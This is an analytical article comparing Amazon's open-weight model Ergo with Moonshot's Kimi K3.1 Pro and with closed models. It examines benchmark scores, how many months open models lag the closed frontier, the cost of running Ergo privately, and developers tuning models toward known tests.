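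The remark is a little harsh, since Ergo overtook every earlier American open-weight model. But it is accurate about Moonshot, whose lead is larger than Lambert suggested. Lambert put K3.1 Pro in the low 40s on the Intelligence Index, but it scores 47 to Ergo's 38, according to Gupta in The Register's 2 December article, *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*. If Lambert is right that Inkling 2 Small is in the low 30s, Ergo closed only about 40% of the gap between that model and K3.1 Pro, not the half or more that his estimates implied.

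In *Amazon Ergo*, Cornelißen (2026), founder of the German site KIberblick, sees no compelling reason for companies to switch if they already run Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek on their own servers. Cornelißen also notes that Amazon left DeepSeek out of its comparisons. Amazon's claim to rank first or second on coding tests therefore covers only the open-weight models it chose to include.

Amazon doesn't claim to have caught the best closed models either. In the re:Invent keynote, Gillin reported, DeSantis said Ergo was "not quite as good as the latest generation of closed-weight models", but that it was close, and ahead of the best models from "just a few months ago". The claim about older models is fair if "a few" means six, which is about what Lambert and Raschka calculated. Admitting that Ergo trailed was unusual for a product launch, and it suggests that Amazon did not expect to sell Ergo on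 its ranking.

### Patel's argument about talent

Dylan Patel argued in November that American developers of open models are short of talent, not money, which is a reason to expect their disadvantage to last. In the exchange that Lambert quoted, Patel pointed out that DeepMind, Meta and xAI had regularly fallen behind the best Chinese models while spending more. Lambert added that NVIDIA's Nemotron project had strong people and the right ambition but still hadn't fully delivered.

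These examples are good evidence that money isn't enough, but weaker evidence for the claim about talent, because DeepMind and Meta are two of the four places where Patel said most of the best people work. If they still fell behind Chinese laboratories, something besides a shortage of talent must have held them back, such as poor management or a decision to concentrate on other products. A team's skill is also hard to measure except by the models it produces, so if Amazon's next model beats Moonshot's, people will probably conclude that Amazon had the talent all along.

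Patel was speaking more than two weeks before Ergo came out, so he could not have taken it into account. Some of what is known about Ergo does count against him. Amazon is not on his list of four, it had lost the leaders of its earlier AI work within the previous year, and the team that built Ergo was eleven months old. Patel had praised the staff of Thinking Machines, yet Amazon's model scores higher than Inkling 2 Small. (The name suggests that Inkling 2 Small is not the largest model Thinking Machines could build, so the comparison isn't quite even.)

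On the other hand, Amazon has the advantage in scale that Patel thought a competitor would need. Amazon forecasts $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Herrera. Only a small part of that can have gone into Ergo, but no startup has comparable resources, and Amazon still finished behind a startup. Ergo is therefore evidence that a very rich company outside the top four can build a good open-weight model.

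Patel's own firm reviewed Ergo on 4 December in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) called the model's design "very conservative" and found none of the architectural innovations that developers have introduced since DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, such as new ways of passing information between layers. They meant this partly as praise, and applauded the team for resisting fancy designs and concentrating on its data.

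They did find one design choice that no other leading open-weight model uses. Inside each expert, a simple formula determines how strongly each signal is passed on. Most open models use a formula called SwiGLU, which needs an extra set of parameters and an extra round of multiplication. Ergo uses squared ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and squares the rest. The main benefit is speed, because the formula takes little computation and the software can skip work on the zeros.

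If Amazon came second with a design that is mostly two years old, inventing new designs probably isn't what holds American developers back. The scarce skills may be preparing data and managing long training runs. The shortage Patel describes could include those skills, but a company with Amazon's engineering staff can probably hire or teach them more easily than a talent for original research.

### The case for control

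Jason Anderson, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Herrera that Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, had said in July that companies were moving to cheaper open models to rein in spending (Nolan, 2026, *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs*). DeSantis told the conference that customers wanted a competitive open model "from a partner they trust", and Millward reports that he gave security, regulation and continuity of supply as their reasons. On the earnings call that Lambert recalled, Andy Jassy mentioned customers' wish for control as well as their worry about China.

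Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, made the strongest claim when he told GeekWire, in a remark Gupta quotes, that there wasn't really a "competitive, viable" American open-weight model and that there should be. That understates the competition, since *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) lists NVIDIA, Meta, Arcee and Reflection among the American companies that already offered open-weight models, though it adds that these models, like Ergo, trail the frontier.

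All four executives work for the company selling the model, so outside evidence is more useful, and some of it supports them. According to Gupta, the research firm Futurum found that 42% of the businesses it surveyed used open-weight models in production, mostly for routine and sensitive work. Rank should matter least for those kinds of work, because a routine job doesn't need the best model and a company may not be willing to send sensitive data to the best model's owner. Millward cites a Capgemini survey in which 59% of senior executives said AI spending had gone well over budget, by 24% on average. Millward also cites figures from the software company Databricks, whose customers send requests to many models through its gateway. Open-weight models handled 7.3% of that traffic in July and 30.9% in November.

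The Databricks figures are the most striking, but they only partly support Amazon's argument. The increase came before Ergo existed, when the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Many customers evidently wanted open weights enough to use whatever was available. The figures don't show how many others were waiting for a strong American model, and Amazon is counting on that group.

The two resellers that Millward interviewed were also positive, though both are AWS partners that earn money by helping companies adopt AI. Chris Jangareddy of Deloitte, which in September had opened a practice for building applications on open models, called Ergo "a step in the right direction". Sharan Gurunathan of Presidio said open-weight models and models with under 100 billion parameters could do a good deal of work, especially coding. Presidio is testing this by giving about 50 of its heaviest AI users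 laptops powerful enough to run small models. This is an example of a company choosing control and low cost over rank, but it only weakly supports the case for Ergo, which has more than ten times as many parameters and won't run on a laptop.

Wood also argued that speed can improve results as well as save time. By his reasoning, as Fried reports it, an agent writes something, tests it and refines it, so a faster model can fit more rounds into the same hour. This is plausible for software, where automatic tests can show whether a new attempt is better. It is less plausible for a job like reviewing contracts, where more rounds may just produce more unchecked drafts. Faster writing also doesn't speed up the rest of the job. If an agent spends half its time writing and half waiting for programs to run, making the writing 5.5 times faster, as Turbo does, shortens the whole job by about 41%.

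Rank matters most when mistakes are expensive. Amazon reports that on its internal coding test, Ergo completes about 65% of the tasks on the first try and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 about 85%. A company that used Ergo for such work would have to find and fix more than twice as many failures. If each one took an engineer an hour to fix, the extra labor would cost far more than the model. But if an automatic test catches the failure and the agent tries again, the cheaper model could easily be the better choice.

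### What it costs to run Ergo privately

Full control means running the model on hardware the company owns or rents for itself. Even the smallest official version of Ergo, at 626 gigabytes, is far too large for an office computer. Cornelißen cites SGLang's setup guide, which lists four of NVIDIA's GB300 chips or eight of its B200s as the minimum. Either option has much more memory than the file takes up. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes, which leaves roughly 900 gigabytes for everything else.

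A server needs that room to store intermediate results for all the text in every conversation it is handling, and a long agent job can involve hundreds of thousands of tokens. Ergo's design reduces the amount stored. According to Xie and colleagues, only a quarter of its attention layers need to keep the full history, while the rest look back only over recent text.

Ergo is at least easier to host than its main rival. In aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), the Belgian chip-research institute imec tested several open-weight models on 64 coding tasks. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which left too little free memory on an eight-chip B200 server, so imec had to use B300 chips, which cost about 20% more. K3.1 Pro is the same model with more post-training, so it should need similar hardware.

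An eight-chip server of the kind Ergo needs sells for $400,000 to $500,000, according to price guides that Gupta cites. A company can rent one instead, but that may not save money compared with Bedrock. Gupta reports that when the technical site ComputingForGeeks ran Ergo on a rented server with eight H200 chips, it cost about twice as much as using the model through Amazon. This was a single test in the model's first days, and better software will probably lower the cost.

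To match what $450,000 buys on Amazon's Bedrock, a company's own server would have to generate roughly 690 tokens a second, day and night, for three years. This estimate again uses the 100-step agent job, which generates 100,000 tokens and costs about $0.69 on Bedrock when 95% of its input is cached. At that price, $450,000 would buy about 650,000 jobs, or nearly 600 a day. The company would also have to pay for electricity and staff to run the server.

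Imec's server produced far less than that, generating a total of 170 tokens a second with GLM-5.2 on eight B200s and 16 users at once. A well-tuned server running Ergo might do several times better, but few companies keep their machines busy day and night. aistack cites average utilization of 15 to 22% for company systems that serve internal developers, because demand is concentrated in the afternoon and disappears at night. At 22%, the server would need to generate over 3,100 tokens a second whenever it was in use.

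The result depends heavily on caching. If Bedrock could not reuse any text, the same job would cost $5.30, and the server would break even at about 90 tokens a second. Companies therefore have a better case for buying hardware if their jobs share little text or if they can schedule automated work overnight. Even so, imec said the reason to buy chips was "probably not to save money", and considered data that cannot leave the building a better reason.

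Customers who host Ergo privately to control it fully also give up much of the speed that Amazon advertises, because that speed depends on Amazon's Trainium chips, which customers can't yet buy. Jassy has said that Amazon will sell Trainium3 to outside companies next year. In imec's tests, privately hosted Kimi K3 took about eight times as long per task as Claude.

Renting will give many companies enough control. According to Cornelißen, AWS says that Bedrock neither stores customers' data nor uses it for training. A customer who dislikes Amazon's terms can use one of the other hosts listed in *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed*. In Bedrock's European regions, however, Ergo is available only through global routing, which can send a request to a data center anywhere in the world. A company that must keep its data in the European Union therefore has to find another host there or run Ergo itself.

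## How many months separate the two countries' best open models

Ergo was 84 days, or nearly three months, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026, measured against the closed frontier. The same scores can also give a gap of 111 or 27 days, depending on the question.

### How to work out a lag

The formula for an open-weight model's lag, as yaroslavvb (2026) gives it in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, is simple:

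lag = D − T

D is the open-weight model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. Replacing D with today's date gives the model's current lag.

Raschka used the day a model's weights became public for D and counted only closed models that the public could use. The scores come from version 1 of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index:

| Model | Score | First closed model to reach it | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
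|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 175 days | 177 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 64 days | 93 days |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Moonshot took 64 days to reach Anthropic's level, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave the figure as 93, which includes 29 days that passed after Moonshot published the weights.

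A model with a short lag can still be well behind today's best closed models. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro and 45 more than Ergo. In June, yaroslavvb made the same point about GLM-5.2. It matched a GPT model that was only 3.4 months old, but by then Fable 5 was well ahead of both.

Each lag is counted from the launch of a single earlier model, and subtracting the lag from the open model's release date shows which one. Llama 3.1 405B came 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. DeepSeek R1 came 130 days after the preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Kimi K3 came 95 days after 23 April 2026, the date Epoch AI gives for GPT-5.5.

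### How one scale can cover several years

Changes to the tests in the Intelligence Index can shift a model's score by several points. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on 9 June, but 60 on the index's 16 June version. Keeping the same tests forever wouldn't work either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is suited to models from a particular era. Old tests become too easy to separate new models, and old models fail almost everything on new tests.

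Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Progress Index on 27 October to get around this. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, it estimates general capability with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates how capable each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. In a common version, the expected score is

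1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − h)))

where c is the model's capability, h is the test's difficulty and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose s is 1, and two models have capabilities of 1 and 3. On an easy test with difficulty 0, they should score about 73% and 95%. On a hard test with difficulty 3, they should score about 12% and 50%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 22 percentage points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one. Once enough models have taken both tests, the method can compare a model that took only the easy one with a model that took only the hard one.

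Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works in a similar way. Its method, "stitching" many separate tests into one scale, comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded.

Nobody can be sure that a point means the same amount of capability everywhere on such a scale, but this doesn't affect the lag in months. If Artificial Analysis doubled the length of the top of its scale, every lag would stay the same, because only the order of the models matters.

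Distances in points are less reliable than distances in time. In time, K3.1 Pro is nearly halfway between Ergo and Fable 5.2, since Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5 and 93 days before Raschka's count. In points, it is 14 above Ergo and 31 below Fable 5.2. Closed models may have improved faster in the autumn, or points near the top of the scale may be easier to gain.

Epoch AI says its index is linear in theory but warns that other things people care about may not increase linearly with it. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research group METR.

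### Three answers from the same scores

The table compares Ergo and K3.1 Pro in three ways. Each comparison uses either K3.1 Pro's launch date, 23 October, or the date its weights came out, 4 November. Amazon launched Ergo and published its weights on the same day.

| Comparison | Using the weights date | Using the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the lags at release | 111 days | 123 days |
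| Difference between the lags on the same day | 84 days | 84 days |
| Wait for an American model at Ergo's level | 27 days | 39 days |

The difference at release, 175 minus 64 days, is the right figure for comparing how quickly the two developers followed the closed companies. The capability Moonshot offered its customers was about two months old, while Amazon's was nearly six months old. But this figure combines the difference in quality with the effect of Ergo's later release.

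Subtracting the two figures for the same day, 177 minus 93, removes that effect. The result, 84 days, is the time between the launches of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, or how long the closed frontier took to get from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's. It will stay the same until one of the countries releases a better open-weight model. This is the most useful figure for a company choosing between the two models today, and the best answer to how far apart the countries are.

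The two releases were 27 days apart. A company that could not use Chinese models had to wait that much longer than its competitors to download a model as good as Ergo. Those 27 days and the 84 days add up to the 111.

As of 3 December, companies needing an American open model as good as K3.1 Pro had been waiting 29 days.

### Was K3.1 Pro the first Chinese model at Ergo's level?

The wait was 27 days only if no earlier Chinese open-weight model was as good as Ergo. The obvious candidate is Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July, but it scored below Ergo on the Progress Index. K3 matched GPT-5.5, so it scored no higher than that model. Ergo scored higher than GPT-5.5, because no closed model had reached 323 before Fable 5.

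The Intelligence Index supports this. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis found that the best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 on version 5, compared with Ergo's 38 in December. A rival could still have appeared unnoticed in the eight days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, but the wait would then be 35 days at most.

K3 does better on other tests. scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot published. A company whose work resembles those 12 tests may have had a Chinese model as good as Ergo since July, which would make the wait 127 days.

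The 27-day figure also slightly favors Amazon, because Moonshot probably had an unreleased model as good as Ergo some time before November. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3, and in that one step its best open model went from below Ergo's level to 14 points above it.

### Why Lambert and Raschka name different models

GPT-5.5, the model Lambert named, came out 222 days before Ergo, which is more than seven months, so Lambert cannot have counted the six months from its release. Lambert also said that counting back six months gives a date of about 2 June and a model from the summer, which fits Raschka's choice, Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 was probably just the last leading closed model that Ergo had beaten.

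On the podcast, Lambert defined the lag as the time since the release of the model that Ergo "finally surpassed", which would give 222 days if taken literally. Raschka's definition is a better measure of lag because it starts from the day customers could first get that level of capability from a closed model.

The choice matters because the two closed models had similar scores. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported Epoch scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, the most capable version of GPT-5.5. If a small error had put Ergo just above GPT-5.5 when the two were level, Ergo's estimated lag would be 47 days too short.

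### Interconnects and Epoch AI

The Interconnects dashboard provides a longer record than Raschka's two December figures. Its usual lag is four to six months for Chinese models and eight to nine for American ones, which puts the American models two to five months behind the Chinese ones. The 84 days between Ergo and K3.1 Pro are still within that range. Amazon shortened the American lag, but Moonshot had just shortened the Chinese one.

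Ergo nevertheless narrowed the gap considerably. On 30 November, the day before its release, K3.1 Pro was 90 days behind the closed frontier. If Inkling 2 Small was eight months behind, or about 240 days, the gap between the two countries was around 150 days, and Ergo reduced it to 84. The estimate is rough because Lambert placed Inkling 2 Small near the old American range from memory.

Epoch AI's figures are older and predate both Kimi K3 and Ergo. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI comparison, from October 2025, put the gap at three months and about 7 points. Since the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese in this period, the four-month figure mainly measures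 China's lag. It agrees with the lower end of the Interconnects range.

A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It compared each country's best models of any kind, and the American ones were closed, so it doesn't measure the gap between open-weight models. The average also includes a period when China was much further behind.

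Epoch's table also allows a rough comparison with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the last American open-weight model to attract this much attention. It came out on 5 August 2025 and scored 140.8, slightly below the 142.2 of the updated R1 that DeepSeek had released on 28 May. The wait for a comparable American model was therefore at least 69 days, compared with 27 for Ergo. However, the gpt-oss and R1 scores are too close to be sure of their order, and gpt-oss was a much smaller model.

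### How much the figures could change

A small change in a score can change a lag by months, because the closed frontier moves in steps. A drop of somewhere between 1 and 14 points would have put K3.1 Pro no higher than Fable 5, which scored at least 323 and less than 337. K3.1 Pro's lag at release would then have been 148 days instead of 64, and its current lag would have equaled Ergo's instead of differing by 84 days.

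Steps of this size are normal. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led its index for about a year, but the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months.

The scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table, with an error range of 148.4 to 159.3. The central score gives a lag of about five months, because Gemini 3 Pro reached that level in November 2025. At the bottom of the range, K2.6 would match GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier. At the top, it would have been ahead of every closed model in the table on its release day. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the lag, since models take many of the same tests and some errors probably affect them all. Even so, the scores are too uncertain to support a lag of exactly 175 or 64 days.

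There are also too few models to establish a trend. Moonshot took 100 days to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro, an advance that took the best closed models 131 days. If it kept up that pace, it would catch up with them in mid-2027. But a similar forecast has already failed. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line on the Intelligence Index until the gap between open and closed models reached zero. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

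Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not take the forecast seriously. When he repeated the calculation on 18 tests, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* likewise found that the lag curve based on the Intelligence Index seemed to collapse at the end and differed noticeably from the one based on Epoch's index.

A single figure for the lag also leaves out large differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

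The measured gap can depend even more on the choice of tests than on the skill being tested. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public data but eight to ten months behind on tests with private data. None of these studies included Ergo, so the gap between Ergo and K3.1 Pro could be much more or less than 84 days in any particular kind of work.

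The Progress Index also shows each model at its best setting. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored far higher at maximum effort than at low effort, but cost about ten times as much per task. A company that normally runs closed models on cheaper settings may find that Ergo is less than six months behind what it uses.

It can be hard to decide when a closed model became available. A week after Anthropic released Fable 5, Artificial Analysis listed it as "currently unavailable" and named Claude Opus 4.8 as the best model people could use. Raschka counts from the first day of release, but a company that needed uninterrupted access might count from a later date, which would shorten Ergo's lag.

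Counting unreleased models would make Ergo's lag longer. Raschka notes that closed companies may have reached these scores earlier in private, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a widening gap between the most advanced private models and what the public can use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April but gave it only to selected organizations. If Mythos was already at Ergo's level, Ergo was 238 days, or nearly eight months, behind it. K3.1 Pro's lag would also grow if Anthropic had a private model at K3.1 Pro's level before September. The gap between Ergo and K3.1 Pro would change only if Anthropic had kept the two levels of capability private for different lengths of time.

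## What the test scores show and how far to trust them

An estimate of the lag in months can't be more reliable than the scores it is based on. Ergo's scores come from the twelve tests Amazon reported when it released the model on 1 December 2026, and from measurements that outsiders have published since. In most of these results, Ergo scores below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and above most other open-weight models. The main exceptions are three tests that Amazon built for its own use, on which Ergo comes first.

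### Amazon's twelve tests

Amazon compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models and five closed ones. These are the results for Ergo, three of its open-weight rivals and Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Inkling 2 Small | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (internal) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 51.3 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (internal) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 60.1 |
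| Code Quality (internal) | 32.1 | 28.1 | 19.7 | 26.6 | 49.6 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 25.9 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 12.9 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 68.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 61.2 |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 8.8 | 57.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 69.5 |
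| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 | 1615 | 1672 | 1498 | 1527 | 1797 |

Briefcase-AA uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and the other scores are out of 100. Ergo leads the open-weight models on the three internal tests and FrontierSWE v2, and Kimi leads on the other eight. Among American open-weight models, Ergo comes first on every test except GDPval-AA.

Ergo's one public win is too narrow to mean much. Amazon ran FrontierSWE v2 on Ergo but took GLM-5.3's score, which is only 1.3 points lower, from a public leaderboard. Two testers can easily differ by more than that on the same model. On Terminal-Bench Science, for example, Amazon measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 67.9, while Artificial Analysis put it at 63 in October.

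There is no sign that Amazon understated the scores of Kimi, its main rival. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 34 on Terminal-Bench Science, slightly less than Amazon did, and 67 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly more. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so the difference there is two or three tasks.

Some of Kimi's leads are also within this margin. It beats Ergo by 3.7 points on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and by less than one point on ProgramBench. But Kimi leads by 17 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 14 on Terminal-Bench Science, which is too much to explain by differences between testers. In both Terminal-Bench tests, the model types commands into a computer and gets credit for a task only if the result passes automatic checks. The science version has 70 research tasks from five fields. Ergo completes about a fifth of them, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3.

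Only two of Ergo's twelve scores come from independently run leaderboards, and those two are among its best. AutomationBench-AA has 657 jobs in which the model operates business software, and a model that breaks one of a job's safety rules gets no credit for that job. Briefcase-AA, which Artificial Analysis (2026) built with industry experts, has 91 tasks from simulated office projects that would last several weeks. The model is given thousands of files to search through.

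Kimi scores slightly higher than Ergo on both tests. On the usual Elo formula, a 57-point lead means judges would prefer Kimi's work to Ergo's about 58% of the time. Ergo scores slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on both tests. Of the scores in Amazon's table, these are the best for comparing Ergo with closed models, because outsiders ran the tests and keep the tasks private.

Ergo ranks sixth of the eight open-weight models on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, behind models including Inkling 2 Small and Meta's Muse Spark Open. The test barely separates strong models from weak ones. All thirteen models score between 78.7 and 90.8, and Claude Fable 5.2, which beats Ergo on the other eleven tests, scores lower than Ergo here. Artificial Analysis dropped a later version of GDPval-AA from its index in October. Ergo's rank is therefore weak evidence that it is worse at office work, especially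 since it did well on Briefcase-AA.

Amazon left out Alibaba's Qwen as well as DeepSeek, whose absence Cornelißen noted. Including DeepSeek would probably not have changed the overall picture. In Artificial Analysis's October tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched GLM-5.3 overall and scored 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, less than Amazon reports for Ergo. It might have done better on code quality. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that it scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test in which models propose changes to real software projects, while Kimi scored 25.5%.

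### Amazon's internal tests

Amazon calls its internal collection FMR-Bench, after the Frontier Model Research team that built Ergo. The tasks come from Amazon businesses ranging from retail to chip design, and Amazon says it kept them out of Ergo's training data. It considers them the "most objective measure" of how the model will handle customers' problems.

Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head of AI, expressed a similar view before the re:Invent conference of 2025. He told a reporter that "none of these benchmarks are real", as quoted in Briefly's *Amazon's bet that AI benchmarks don't matter*. He said a real comparison would require all developers to use the same training data and completely held-out tests. Amazon's Nova model ranked 79th on the public leaderboard LMArena at the time, so the company had an interest in dismissing benchmarks. But Prasad was partly right, because a model can't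 have memorized the answers to a test it has never seen.

Keeping the FMR-Bench tasks out of training doesn't remove every advantage Ergo could have on them. Developers normally produce many versions of a model and keep the ones that test well. If the team used FMR-Bench to choose between versions of Ergo, it favored versions that do well on these tasks, even without training on them. Ergo may also have learned from other Amazon code that resembles the code in the tests. Amazon chose which internal results to publish, and no outsider can rerun the tests.

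Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's internal tests but on only one of the nine public ones, which is the pattern a home advantage would produce. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot trained Kimi heavily for public tests and Amazon's private tasks exposed its weaknesses. AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA help separate these explanations because their tasks are private but don't belong to Amazon. Kimi wins both, so at least some of Ergo's lead on FMR-Bench probably comes from a home advantage.

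On Amazon's internal tests, Ergo compares much less well with closed models than with open ones. Ergo is 3 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on the public DeepSWE but 20 behind it on AI SWE, Amazon's main internal coding test. On Ultra Long Horizon, Ergo's 20.5 is the best open-weight score, but Fable 5.2 gets 72.6. A company rigging its tests would be unlikely to publish such results. FMR-Bench is good evidence that Ergo is far behind the best closed models in long coding jobs, and weaker evidence that it is better than Kimi.

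### Time and cost per task

Amazon's averages of $1.41 per task for Ergo and $1.58 for Kimi also come from AI SWE. A customer also pays for failed tasks, so it makes sense to divide each average by the share of tasks the model completed. That gives $2.16 per completed task for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi, which makes Ergo 20% cheaper instead of 11%.

This depends on Ergo succeeding more often than Kimi, which it does on Amazon's tasks but not on most others. Kimi completes far more tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so if each attempt cost the same there, a completed task would cost $3.05 with Ergo and $2.50 with Kimi.

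The difference per attempt is surprisingly small. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists Kimi's October prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with 90% off for cached input. Amazon charges half as much for Ergo's input, less than a third as much for its output and about a seventh as much for cached text. If Amazon used those prices for Kimi, Ergo's average task would have cost at least $2.82 at Kimi's rates. Ergo therefore probably reads and writes far more tokens than Kimi to do the same job, or reuses less cached text.

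The completion times suggest the same thing. Artificial Analysis measured Kimi at 77 tokens a second and Amazon advertises more than 400 for Ergo, yet Ergo finished its tasks only about 1.5 times as fast. Some of that time is spent running programs, which a faster model can't shorten, but a model also loses some of its speed advantage if it writes more. Kimi already writes a lot. It used 150 million tokens on the October version of the Intelligence Index, when the median for comparable models was 87 million. A company that compares only the price lists would expect Ergo to save much more money than it did in Amazon's own test.

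### Ergo on the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is the most useful outside check because one company runs all the tests in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests in version 5, with a quarter of the score each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability:

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
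| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Completes linked tasks in long office projects | 15% | Private |
| AutomationBench-AA | Operates business software | 5% | Private |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 5% | Public |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in real open-source projects | 15% | Private |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes technical jobs with typed commands | 10% | Public |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out research with typed commands | 15% | Public |
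| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | Private |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers factual questions, with credit for not making things up | 15% | Private |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard exam questions | 10% | Public |

Ergo's score of 38 comes from this version. Artificial Analysis published a score of 46 for Kimi on 27 October, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. The Register's figure of 47 is closer to that than Lambert's low 40s, and the one-point difference could come from a later run or an update. Ergo is therefore about 8 points behind Kimi and 6 ahead of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which both scored 32.

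These results support the order in Amazon's table, and they are stronger evidence for it because 55% of the index comes from five tests that Amazon didn't report. The other four are among Amazon's twelve. On Amazon's figures, three of those four, Terminal-Bench-Science (2.2 points), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (1.7) and AutomationBench-AA (0.2), account for about half of Kimi's 8-point lead. The rest must come from the fourth, Briefcase, and the five tests that Amazon left out, which cover areas including factual knowledge, physics and long documents, so Kimi's lead is evidently not confined to a couple of terminal tests.

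Ergo's score of 38 also looks modest next to closed models. Opus 5.5 led the index in October with 58 at its highest effort setting and scored 35 at its lowest. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, scored 36. Ergo did slightly better than Haiku and Opus at its lowest setting, so a customer who uses a cheap closed model may lose little by switching, while one who pays for the best would notice the difference.

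Earlier versions of the index gave the same models much higher scores. Kimi's 55, which still appears in some reports, comes from version 4.3.2. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on version 4.1.1 in August, nearly twice its current score.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an even better example, scored 47.7 in June, almost 10 points more than Ergo's score today, and was then the top American open-weight model, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). It comes last on all twelve of Amazon's tests and scores zero on four of them. It also scores only 3 out of 100 on the independent AutomationBench-AA leaderboard, so a bad setup by Amazon is probably not the cause. More likely, the tests changed, and Nemotron can't do much of the long, independent work that testers now emphasize.

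### Training toward known tests

When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 to version 5, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12. That fits Lambert's complaint that the old version scored open-weight models too highly. One possible reason is that developers had trained those models toward its tests.

This can happen in several ways. The crudest is contamination, in which test questions and answers end up in the training data, sometimes by accident. More often, a developer studies a public test and builds thousands of practice tasks like it for reinforcement learning. The model then improves at that kind of task, but its score exaggerates how much it has improved at the work the test is supposed to represent. A developer can also keep whichever version of a model scores best, much as Amazon may have done with FMR-Bench.

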